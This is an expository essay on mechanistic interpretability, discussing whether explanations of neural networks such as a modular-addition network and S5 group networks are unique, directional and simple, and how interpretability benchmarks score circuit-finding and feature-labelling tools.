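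A set that contains only the data is always optimal, so here too the data can serve as its own explanation. Grünwald and Vitányi therefore recommend the optimal set with the shortest program, which should contain the structure in the data and none of the noise. Suppose the adding network gets 20 answers wrong in no particular pattern. A suitable set then contains every table that differs from the rule in exactly 20 places. This correctly separates the rule from the errors, because describing the set takes the rule and the number 20, and picking out the right table from the set takes about 348 bits.

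If the network makes no errors, the recommended set contains only the correct table, so the table is its own best model. This does little harm, because a table this simple has a short program. But for some complex strings, the simplest optimal set also contains essentially nothing but the string, so choosing the simplest set doesn't stop these strings from being their own explanations.

The method also gives no reason to prefer addition to subtraction, because both pick out the same correct lines. It separates an explanation from what it explains only by assuming that the regular part explains the particular case. That may be enough for a law and its instances, but it can't settle whether a flagpole explains its shadow or the reverse, because both are particular cases.

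Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a different approach in 2010, which is meant to tell causes from effects. Their assumption is that nature chooses a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect independently of each other. The position of the sun, for example, contains no information about the shape of a flagpole. If so, describing the cause and the mechanism separately should take no more bits than describing things the other way round:

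K(P(cause)) + K(P(effect|cause)) ≤ K(P(effect)) + K(P(cause|effect)), up to a constant

This doesn't contradict the result that order makes no difference, because in that result the second description can use the first, while here each part has to be described on its own.

For example, suppose a machine receives the numbers 0 to 112 equally often and sorts them into ten groups in no particular pattern. The numbers have a very short description, and listing each number's group takes about 375 bits. If we start from the groups instead, we first describe how common each group is, which takes about 43 bits in a plain code, and then list which numbers belong to each group, which takes another 375 bits. The first 43 bits are redundant, because anyone with the list can count the numbers in each group. This redundancy shows that we started from the effect.

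Some processes leave no such overlap. If the second input to the adding network is always 50 and the first comes from an irregular selection of numbers, we can describe the selection and add 50, or describe the answers and subtract 50. Both descriptions take the same number of bits.

The assumption is also doubtful inside a trained network, because training fits each layer to the others. In the adding network, the first layer places the inputs on five circles, and the last step uses the same five. Specifying which five of the 56 possible frequencies the circles use takes about 22 bits, and separate descriptions of the activations and of the later weights would both have to include those bits. So the cause and the mechanism share information even in the correct direction. The comparison may still give the right answer, but the assumption no longer justifies trusting it.

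### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct way to find the direction of explanation is to change one thing and see whether the other changes. Sawing a metre off the flagpole shortens the shadow, but changing the shadow by putting a sloping board under it leaves the flagpole the same. In the adding network, changing the first input from 100 to 101 changes the answer to 38, but overwriting the answer with 38 after the network has produced it leaves the input at 100.

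Zámečník (2021), in *Towards a Universal Account of Asymmetry in Non-causal Explanations*, considers James Woodward's theory the standard version of this idea. In that theory, an explanation has to show how the thing explained would have differed under different conditions. The direction of explanation comes from the assumption that somebody can, at least in principle, change one thing without directly changing the other.

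This assumption is easy to satisfy for a single number inside a network, since researchers can edit any activation, but harder to satisfy for the quantities that appear in explanations. For example, the network's angle on circle 42 is spread over many activations, so researchers need a good account of how the network represents that angle before they can change it alone.

Interventions also don't work for mathematical facts. In 1735, nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each bridge exactly once, because such a walk requires every piece of land, or all but two, to have an even number of bridges, and the city's layout didn't satisfy this. Woodward applies his theory to the case because builders can change the bridges, but nobody can make the walk possible without changing the layout.

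Marc Lange objects that the dependence runs both ways, since the layout would have been different if the walk had been possible. He thinks Woodward's approach works well for causal explanations only because causes already have a direction, and that each kind of non-causal explanation gets its direction from somewhere else. In some cases, for example, the direction comes from one fact being more necessary than the other. Zámečník replies that Lange doesn't justify these alternatives.

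Zámečník prefers Daniel Kostić's account of explanations that cite the layout of a network, such as the connections between brain regions. This account also uses counterfactuals, but the direction of explanation comes mainly from the question a scientist asks. The question seems too weak to settle the direction on its own, because someone who asks why the flagpole is ten metres tall has made clear what she wants explained, but the length of the shadow is still a bad answer. Kostić's account avoids this problem partly because it also requires the explanation to describe a layout and the thing explained to be a physical property, which assigns the roles in advance.

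The explanation of the adding network also includes a mathematical fact. The network answers 37 partly because 37 is the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. Researchers can't change that fact and rerun the network, but they can intervene on the parts that supposedly carry out the addition. Interventions can therefore test the circles directly, but they can test the rule only through a claim about which parts carry it out.

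### Must every explanation have a direction?

Felline (2018), in *It's a Matter of Principle*, denies that explanation is inherently asymmetric. In Felline's view, the flagpole example seems to have a natural direction because people usually want to know how something came about. Causal explanations have a direction, but other kinds of explanation needn't have one.

Felline's main examples are attempts to derive quantum theory from a few principles about information. One version starts from the principles that no information travels faster than light and that nobody can perfectly copy the information in an unknown state. It then derives entanglement, a kind of correlation between separate particles that classical physics doesn't allow. Another version could start from entanglement and derive one of the other principles. Felline accepts both as potential explanations. Which one is correct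 depends on which set of principles is better overall, judged by qualities such as simplicity and scope.

If that is right, a global measure could suit such cases because it can compare whole sets of principles. The direction of explanation would run from the statements that the best set uses as starting points to those it derives as consequences. But several sets may be equally good, in which case the asymmetry disappears.

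For the flagpole, Felline relies on a story by Bas van Fraassen in which somebody builds the flagpole to a certain height so that it casts a shadow of a certain length. The shadow then seems to explain the flagpole's height. Gijsbers remarks that this argument has found little support, and there is a good reason to resist it, because the height is explained by the builder's *wish* for a shadow of that length, which existed before the flagpole did. The wish would explain the height even if constant cloud kept the flagpole from ever casting a shadow.

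Similarly, the adding network has its circles because circles led to correct answers, and training adjusted the weights according to how good the answers were. In this sense the answers explain the weights. But those answers came earlier in training, and the weights they shaped now explain later answers. The two explanations run in opposite directions only if we ignore when the network gave each answer.

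### Information that a network doesn't use

Interpretability researchers meet the asymmetry problem whenever they use a probe, a small classifier they train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe works backwards from an effect of the input to the input, as a surveyor does when she works out a flagpole's height from its shadow. She can do this whether or not anything else uses the shadow.

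A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Before training, the adding network represents each of the numbers 0 to 112 by a random list of 128 values. Because there are more values than numbers, a simple linear probe can almost certainly learn any division of the 113 numbers into two classes. It can learn labels assigned by coin toss as well as it can learn which numbers are even. It will also classify new pairs of inputs perfectly, as long as the first number in each pair appeared in its training data. Only a test on numbers it has never seen would reveal that it has memorised the labels.

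Training doesn't remove the problem. The trained network's early activations still identify the first input, so a sufficiently flexible probe can detect whether it is even. By any measure of information, this is almost exactly one bit about the input, because 57 of the possible numbers are even and 56 are odd. But whether the number is even doesn't by itself affect the answer. Replacing 100 and 50 with 99 and 51 makes the first number odd and leaves the answer at 37. If only the 100 is replaced, with 98, the first number stays even but the answer changes to 35.

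Researchers therefore have to change information inside the network to find out whether the network uses it. Nanda and colleagues removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, and the adding network then did worse than random guessing. Finding those directions with a probe wouldn't have shown that the network's answers depend on them.

Such tests can still mislead. Editing the activations so that 100 becomes 99 would make the first number odd and change the answer to 36. A researcher who saw only this result might conclude that the network uses whether the number is even or odd. She has to compare edits that change this property with edits that don't, and to choose the right ones she has to know that the sum matters. A test can also miss information that the network uses. If the network stores the same information in two places, deleting either copy may not change the answer,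 even though the answer depends on that information.

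## Can an explanation be short, accurate and still wrong?

Addition modulo 113 is a group, meaning a set with a rule for combining any two members to give a member of the set. One member leaves the others unchanged when combined with them, and each member has an inverse that undoes it. Researchers have trained small networks on several groups and have published two different explanations of the same kind of network trained on one group, S5.

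S5 consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. The network receives two rearrangements and must output their combination, so there are 14,400 possible input pairs. Each neuron in its single hidden layer has one number for every possible first rearrangement and one for every possible second rearrangement. The neuron adds the two numbers that match the input pair and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

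### Matrices, cosets and points on a sphere

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explains these networks with matrices. One can assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations, so the explanation again involves circles. On this account, the network turns both inputs into matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the candidate whose matrix matches the product. In four networks that add modulo 113, this explanation captured 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores. In one network trained on S5, the matrices captured over 99.9 per cent of the variance in the weights that read the inputs and produce the scores, but only 59 per cent of the variance in the scores.

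Stander, Yu and colleagues gave a different account in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). The 24 rearrangements that leave object 4 in place form a smaller group inside S5. Its cosets are the sets of 24 rearrangements that move object 4 to the same place, one set for each of the five places. On this account, a neuron responds only to which of five such sets each input belongs to. Its two numbers cancel when the combined rearrangement moves, for example, object 4 to place 2. For other inputs the neuron can become active, and then it raises the scores of all answers that don't move object 4 to place 2. With enough neurons of this kind, the network can rule out every answer but one.

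Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly, but neither explains precisely how the neurons work together. They proposed a third account. One set of matrices for S5 moves five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions onto one another, much as rearranging four objects moves the corners of a tetrahedron. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points. After the inputs have moved the two points, the neuron compares how far each lies along a fixed direction, which is the same for all neurons. Summing over all 25 pairs gives each candidate answer a score that depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

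Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's numbers for an input have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. The third description is also much shorter, measured by how many numbers it takes to write down a neuron that uses these four-dimensional matrices. The counts below follow from Wu and colleagues' definitions and ignore small errors in the fit.

| Account | Numbers needed per neuron |
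|---|---|
| The weights as they are | 360 |
| Cosets | 130 |
| Matrices | 48 |
| Points on a sphere | 2, plus the names of two points |

A neuron has three lists of 120 numbers, one for each of the two inputs and one for the scores. The coset account reduces each input list to five numbers but gives little information about the scores. In the matrix account, each list is a mixture of the 16 entries of a four-by-four matrix. In the third account, a reader who knows the pair of points and the shared direction needs only two scale factors to complete the description.

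This account also explains why networks learn one set of four-dimensional matrices for S5 much more often than another of the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common set needs only five points and 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons.

### What the proofs settled

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and turned the accounts into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy with less computation than trying every input. The proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of only 0 per cent for every network. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from the account based on matrices either, because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply them.

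The proof based on points guaranteed 50.4 per cent on average and took 0.75 seconds, while trying every input took 2.20 seconds. Inspection showed that the account doesn't hold in 45 of the networks, either because the neurons don't share a direction or because some pairs of points are missing. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

A guarantee of 0 doesn't refute the coset account, since all 100 networks had the properties that both earlier papers described. Wu and colleagues also wrote the proof for the rival account themselves, and they acknowledge that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been too strong. Their better argument is that many choices of weights would fit the coset description and still perform badly, so cosets can't be the whole reason these networks perform well.

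The proofs also give only a rough measure of how incomplete an explanation is. In the networks whose neurons don't share a direction, the directions all lie in one plane, so describing them takes only about one extra number per neuron. Even so, the guarantee falls to 0.

Earlier interventions on the S5 networks had seemed to support the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller group that could provide useful cosets, so the networks can't be using them. The results were much the same, so passing these tests doesn't show that a network uses cosets. Exchanging the weights for the two inputs reduced average accuracy to 1 per cent in the S5 networks and 4 per cent in the networks that add. Reversing the sign of one input's numbers reduced it to 0 in both, and reversing the signs for both inputs did not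 reduce it in either.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

The dispute over S5 led to an account that includes the correct parts of both earlier ones. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests rule out all but one explanation, even in the simplest cases. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit.

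Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret it, while others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches, and uniqueness failed in four ways:

- 85 different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own.
- Each circuit had many consistent interpretations, which assign a logic gate such as AND or OR to each neuron. There were 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
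- The two algorithms they tested both matched the network perfectly when they intervened on it.
- The same algorithm matched in several places. For the two algorithms together, there were 159 ways to assign their steps to neurons.

The median number of explanations rose as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, from 38 to 910,000 for the approach that starts with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit. The numbers fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, up to four, which Méloux and colleagues had expected because such a network should have less spare capacity. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

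Many of these explanations differ less than one would expect from the totals. In another XOR network, one neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) if the researcher counts activations above −0.003 as 1, and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) if the threshold is 0.321. The neuron's activation is evidently highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. A variable with three values could represent this, and NAND and NOR would then be partial descriptions of that variable. They are rival interpretations only because Méloux and colleagues restrict variables to two values.

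But the search also missed some interpretations, because it never spread a logic gate over several neurons. The networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues accept that larger ones might not have the problem, though they say someone would have to show this.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The test that both XOR algorithms passed comes from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one. A researcher proposes an algorithm and a translation map, which specifies where and how the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. The researcher then makes matching interventions on the algorithm and the network.

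Suppose a researcher claims that certain activations in a network that adds two numbers store the first number. She runs the network on 100 and 50, then on 7 and 20, and copies those activations from the second run into the first. The same swap in her proposed algorithm gives 7 + 50 = 57. If the network also outputs 57, the claim passes the test. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

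The full theory requires the algorithm to match the network on every variable, not just the output. Intervening on the network and then translating its state should give the same values as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the algorithm. In a comparison of these tests on the Alignment Forum, Erik explains that researchers usually compare only the outputs, because comparing the steps in between requires an explicit translation of each one. This weaker test can therefore accept an algorithm with invented steps, as long as those steps don't affect the output.

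Causal scrubbing, a method from the research organisation Redwood Research, makes only the swaps that shouldn't matter if the explanation is right. If a researcher claims that some layer of the adding network stores only the sum, she can replace its activations for 100 and 50 with those for 99 and 51, and the answer should still be 37. But causal scrubbing always accepts the explanation that every part of the network stores everything it receives, because that explanation allows no swaps. We learn no more from it than from a printout of the weights. Causal scrubbing is stricter in another respect, because it makes separate copies of shared parts and so can mix activations from more inputs at once. Erik concludes that each of these practical tests probably accepts some explanations that the others reject.

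### When the map does the work

Most researchers assume that the translation map is linear, which means that the network stores each variable along certain directions in its activations. The theory itself doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, *any* algorithm for a task matches *any* network that solves it. The proof has four further conditions:

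1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an infinite one.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Roughly, the map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can produce new activations that make the network output the algorithm's answer.

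Sutter and colleagues then tried this in practice. One network had to determine whether two equality checks, one on the first two items and one on the last two, have the same result. With linear maps, the algorithm that makes both checks matched the early layers well and the third layer much less well, which seemed to show where the network stores the results. With non-linear maps, the algorithm matched every layer almost perfectly, so the apparent location depended on the choice of map.

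They also studied language models that had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Their algorithm uses one variable to record whether the first or second name is repeated, then outputs the other name. Non-linear maps could align this algorithm with small models that can't do the task, and even with untrained models. If a network can't do a task but appears to carry out an algorithm for it, the map must be performing at least part of the computation.

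The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data. In the comparison task, Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that copies the first item before working out the answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every map they trained, and they suspect their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough. In the sentence task, maps trained on one set of names generalised to new sentences with those names but failed on new names. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some of these false matches, but an ordinary test set isn't enough.

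### Paying for the map

A complicated map can hide as much information as a table of answers, so a fair measure of description length has to include it:

total length = algorithm + map + results that they fail to predict

If yes and no are equally common in the comparison task, recording the result of an intervention takes one bit. A linear map for a layer of 16 neurons is a rotation or reflection with 120 adjustable numbers, which take 960 bits to store at 8 bits each. Even if the map predicts every result correctly, it saves no bits overall until it has covered more than 960 results. A non-linear map of 20,000 bits would have to cover more than 20,000. If the non-linear map were right only 80 per cent of the time, it would save 0.28 bits per result and would have to cover about 72,000.

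Since researchers can run as many interventions as they like, almost any map that generalises will eventually save bits compared with having no explanation. An explanation should therefore be compared with other explanations of the same results. For example, one false explanation of the adding network is that it carries digits. To make this explanation pass, a map has to work out both numbers from the circles and calculate the carry. After a swap, it also has to find activations that make the later layers give the answer the explanation requires. To do all this, the map will probably have to contain most of the true explanation, in which case dropping the carrying and keeping the circles makes the description shorter.

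The experiments on language models fit this view. In a model with 410 million weights, the most complicated map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, even before the model could do the task. Simpler non-linear maps became perfect later in training, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. As the model learned the task, the map had less to do. A description that counts only the algorithm therefore seems to match the model equally well throughout training, while one that also counts the simplest map that works gets shorter as the model learns.

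Sutter and colleagues say that there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The same problem arose for probes, and researchers proposed several solutions, including description length, without settling it. Description length measures accuracy and complexity in the same unit, bits, but researchers still have to choose the code. A code that gives linear maps short descriptions already favours the view that networks store information linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. The choice of code matters little when one map is far longer than the other, for example because it has a separate entry for every name, but it matters a lot when a slightly non-linear map is slightly more accurate.

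### Is one explanation enough?

Méloux and colleagues describe, but don't fully endorse, a pragmatic view that explanations should be judged by whether they help people predict and control the network, so it needn't matter that several pass. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. Defenders of the swapping test have also answered critics by pointing out that its explanations still predict and control behaviour, even if the interventions activate pathways the network doesn't normally use.

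The opposing view is that understanding requires a single account. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people want one coherent story and feel a question is unresolved if they get several. They also note that interpretability papers routinely refer to "the circuit" for a task.

Incompatible explanations usually predict different results for interventions that nobody has tried yet. For example, the carrying explanation and the circles explanation predict different effects from deleting frequency 42. Anyone who wants to control the network therefore has a practical reason to find out which is right. That is a better reason to care than people's wish for a single explanation, which is only weak evidence that one exists. There is much less reason to choose between two explanations that predict the same result for every possible intervention, as the two formulations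 of mechanics do for every experiment.

Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide between explanations, and ask whether to dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. In their experiments, simplicity never singled out one explanation, but it can still rule some out. In the second XOR network, 4 of the 56 formulas they listed for XOR passed the swapping test. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "it is not the case that both are 1 or neither is", which uses the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged, so the two are arguably one explanation in different words. The other two compute XOR and then check again that at least one input is 1. This extra check never changes the result, so we can rightly reject them for being less simple.

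The first and third neurons of the first hidden layer both pass the test for storing the step "at least one input is 1". Naming one neuron out of three takes about 1.6 bits, so the two explanations are also equally short, and neither the test nor length can show where the network stores the step. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which an explanation must account for every state of the network and justify leaving any part out. An explanation that mentions only the first neuron would then have to show that the third doesn't matter, and vice versa. If both explanations fail, the network may be using both neurons, in which case the correct explanation is longer than either.

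## What do benchmarks for interpretability tools measure?

Disputes like the one over S5 would be easy to settle if somebody already knew how the network worked, but usually nobody does for an ordinary trained network. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed score, therefore needs a right answer from somewhere else. Some researchers build a known answer into a network. Others rank tools by how well they do on a test that a correct explanation should pass, or measure what people can understand. Few of these scores depend on how simple the explanation is.

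### Networks built around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns readable code into the weights of a transformer. The researcher knows what each part of such a network does because the code specifies it. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024) that compiled networks look very different from trained ones. For example, most of their weights and activations are zero, so a tool that works well on compiled networks may fail on trained ones.

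Gupta and colleagues therefore train new networks to contain the compiled circuits. They assign each step of the program to a part of the network. They then replace a step's value with its value on another input, make the same swap in the matching part of the network, and train the network to give the same output as the program. But if the program computes 3x + 2 and only one of three parts is assigned to compute it, the network can match the program after every swap while the other two parts still affect the output. So they also swap activations in the parts with no assigned step and penalise any change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 small transformers made this way.

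Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit-finding tools on 16 of these networks. Each tool ranks the network's connections, and its score is the chance that a random connection from the true circuit ranks above a random one from outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, scored highest, but the difference between it and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. ACDC was clearly better than a method called subnetwork probing on InterpBench, whereas an earlier comparison, based largely on circuits people had found by hand, found no clear difference between the two.

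Part of this ranking may come from how Gupta and colleagues made the networks. They found that the networks' gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right result. Small gradients handicap tools that rely on them, such as subnetwork probing.

The known circuits are also slightly uncertain. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages had no effect on the output, but replacing them with zeros did. Gupta and colleagues admit that the circuits may not be entirely correct, though many researchers distrust tests that use zeros.

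The score doesn't measure simplicity. Extra connections lower it because they aren't in the planted circuit, and a smaller circuit that did the same job would also lose points if it differed from the planted one.

### Saying what the parts do

Finding a circuit does not explain what its parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 of the InterpBench networks to test whether language model agents can supply that explanation. An agent receives the circuit and a few examples of inputs and outputs, and must give each part one of five labels, describe in words what the part does, and say what the whole network does. One of the networks computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An early layer marks each x, and an attention head then averages the marks.

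The agent looks at the activations, proposes a hypothesis, tests it with an intervention, and tries again if the test fails. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models.

| Result, in per cent | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with the right label | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Credit for descriptions of parts | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
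| Tasks described correctly | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The label scores are the least informative of these results. Of the 163 parts, 72 are labelled "mapper", so an agent that always chose that label would be right 44 per cent of the time. Qwen picked the right label for two thirds of the parts but earned only a quarter of the credit for describing them. The stronger models usually began with a reasonable hypothesis and went wrong later, through incomplete tests or faulty code.

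Khan and colleagues had two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, grade every description, and kept the lower grade because either model's judgement could easily be wrong. The grades agreed well with those of two people on a sample of 17 parts. They do not depend on the length of a description.

Khan and colleagues also tested the agent on a circuit for adding three numbers, which earlier researchers had found in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Using Claude, the agent correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 parts. This is encouraging, but Claude's training data may have included descriptions of such circuits, which is much less likely for the InterpBench networks.

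*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a tool can describe what an unknown function does by running it on inputs the tool selects. The test doesn't involve a network's internals. The benchmark's more than 2,000 functions include formulas, operations on text, and factual relations with exceptions, such as one that gives a country's capital unless the country is in South America.

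The best agent at the time, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. For operations on text, its score depended heavily on how much detail the test required. It scored 82 per cent when another language model used its descriptions to pick the matching example out of three, but 23 per cent when it had to write code that reproduced the function on ten test inputs.

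The instructions in FIND are to give a "good simple description", but length doesn't affect the score. Code for a numeric function passes if its average squared error, for inputs between −128 and 128, is less than a tenth of the function's average square. A program that stored the function's value at all 257 whole numbers in that range and drew straight lines between them would pass for any function that changes slowly, and would score the same as a one-line formula. The rule (a + b) mod 113 would get full marks as a description of the adding network, and describing the circles as well would not raise the score.

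### Scoring circuits in ordinary language models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, wanted to compare tools on ordinary language models, whose true circuits nobody knows. They chose four models and four kinds of task, including arithmetic, school science questions, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". They score a circuit C by

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

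where N is the whole network, ∅ is the network with every connection ablated, and m is how strongly the output favours the right answer over the answer to an altered version of the question. If f is 1, the circuit has the same preference as the whole network.

A tool has to supply circuits of several sizes, starting at 0.1 per cent of the connections. Mueller and colleagues plot f against size and calculate two scores from the curve. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so lower is better. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, so higher is better.

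Circuit size therefore affects both scores, but differences in size among very small circuits barely change them. Suppose a tool's circuits recover nothing until they include a share t of the connections, and match the network perfectly from then on. The exact distance is t, so a tool that needs 1 per cent of the connections gets 0.010, and one that needs 0.1 per cent gets 0.001. In a network with 30,000 connections, specifying the larger circuit takes about 2,420 bits and the smaller about 340. This sevenfold difference in description length changes the score by less than 0.01, and the bit counts don't include a description of what the connections do.

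The unit of size also affects the results. Tools that choose whole parts do badly because including an attention head counts as including all its outgoing connections. The simplest such tool had a distance of 0.38 on GPT-2, compared with 0.03 for its counterpart that chooses connections.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to contain a known circuit for the sentences about Mary and John. This gives a rough check on whether tools that match a network's behaviour also find the right circuit.

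| Tool | Recovering the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Intervening on every connection in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, applied to inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Intervening on every connection gives the best match to GPT-2 but does worse than a random ranking at recovering the known circuit. Information flow routes, which look for parts whose outputs resemble the inputs of later parts, recover the circuit fairly well but match GPT-2 poorly. The table isn't conclusive, because its two columns come from different networks and Mueller and colleagues ran the first method, which is slow, on fewer examples. The results are still a reason not to treat a close match as proof that a tool has found the right circuit.

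*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same scores. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and no method did best on both the performance ratio and distance. One team combined the rankings of several tools and did best on the performance ratio. Another discarded connections whose effect changed sign from one sample to the next, and did especially well on distance.

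The performance ratio can reward an explanation for departing from the network's behaviour. Circuits that matched the network at every size would score 1, but the winning entry scored 2.43 on GPT-2, which means that its circuits favoured the right answer more than twice as strongly as the network does, on average. The ratio is useful for finding the parts that contribute to good performance. But an accurate account of GPT-2 must also include the parts that weaken its preference for the right answer, and Mueller and colleagues recommend the distance for judging such an account.

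### When the right answer is a hypothesis

In MIB's second track, the researcher proposes an algorithm and the tool has to find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, the result of the usual swapping test in causal abstraction.

Some tools look for the variable among neurons, and others among the features of a sparse autoencoder. Both select the best ones using the proposed algorithm. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses the algorithm to learn new directions in the activations. For the variable "which continent is this city on?" in Llama-3.1, the average scores were 75 per cent for DAS, 68 for neurons and 64 for autoencoder features. Swapping the whole set of activations scored 53. DAS had an advantage because it alone could shape its features to fit the algorithm. The comparison between neurons and autoencoder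 features is fairer, and across the benchmark the autoencoder features did not generally score higher than neurons.

The results for addition are harder to interpret, because a low score can mean either that the tool is poor or that the model doesn't use the proposed algorithm, and the benchmark can't distinguish the two. The algorithm adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. The best method scored 54 per cent on average in Llama-3.1, and every method scored at about chance in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form. If language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, as Nikankin and colleagues found, a good tool should fail to find a carry variable.

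A high score can also mislead. The only team that entered this track in the 2025 competition added non-linear steps to DAS, which raised the score for continents in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 per cent and the score for countries from 58 to 70. Arad and colleagues call for more checks, because a flexible enough method can find variables that the network doesn't have. Somewhat reassuringly, the simpler of the team's two entries did about as well as the more flexible one. The simpler entry scored 53 per cent for carrying the one, no better than ordinary DAS. MIB doesn't penalise long maps from activations to variables, so a tool can improve its score here by making the explanation longer.

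SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, is one of two other suites from 2025 that focus on features. It rates sparse autoencoders on eight measures, some of them practical, such as removing a piece of knowledge from a model. Karvonen and colleagues found that better results on the usual measures, sparsity and reconstruction error, didn't reliably lead to better results on the practical ones. SAEBench treats sparsity as a setting, so one can compare autoencoders with similar numbers of active features, but the length of the dictionary doesn't count towards the scores.

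AxBench tests whether tools can detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model's output towards it. It includes very simple baselines, which did well. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered models better than any method that edits activations. Mueller and colleagues note that their own disappointing results for sparse autoencoders agree with AxBench's. A benchmark without such baselines could have ranked the autoencoders against one another without showing that none was needed. AxBench's scores don't measure simplicity.

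### Labels for single neurons

Many tools explain a single neuron or feature with a short label, such as "dogs". Oikarinen, Yan and Weng showed in 2025 that most ways of grading such labels share one form. The grader marks which inputs contain the concept, records how active the neuron is on each input, and calculates how similar the marks and the activity are. The methods differ mainly in how they get the marks and how they measure similarity.

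Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also proposed two sanity checks. One removes many of the correct marks at random, and the other adds many false ones. Either change makes the label a much worse match for the neuron, so the score should fall. Many commonly used scores fail at least one check.

Say a neuron responds to exactly the 100 pictures marked as dogs in a set of 10,000. If we remove half the marks, a score that measures only the share of marked pictures that activate the neuron stays at 100 per cent. If we instead add 100 false marks, a score that measures only the share of pictures activating the neuron that are marked also stays at 100 per cent. The proportion of pictures on which the marks and the neuron agree falls only to 99.5 and 99 per cent respectively. The F1 score, which combines the two shares, falls from 1 to 0.67 in both cases.

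These checks catch labels that are too narrow or too broad, but not labels that are too long. A label that listed the 100 pictures by number would match the neuron perfectly and pass just as well as the word "dogs".

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another kind of check is to apply a tool to a network that has nothing to explain. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They had a language model label the features and tested how well the labels predicted when each feature would be active. The labels did about as well as those for trained transformers, and the standard measures of autoencoder quality were also broadly similar.

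For example, a dictionary of 226 features, one for each value of each input, can describe the adding network's early activations equally well before and after training. Every feature has a short label that is always right, but we can't tell from the dictionary's sparsity or the quality of its labels whether the network can add.

The features of a trained network may still be meaningful even if a random network gets a similar score. Text has a lot of structure, and random weights preserve much of it because the same word always produces the same values at the start of the network. The score therefore partly measures the text. To use it as evidence about what training produced, researchers need to report how far it exceeds the score for a random network, and many studies don't.

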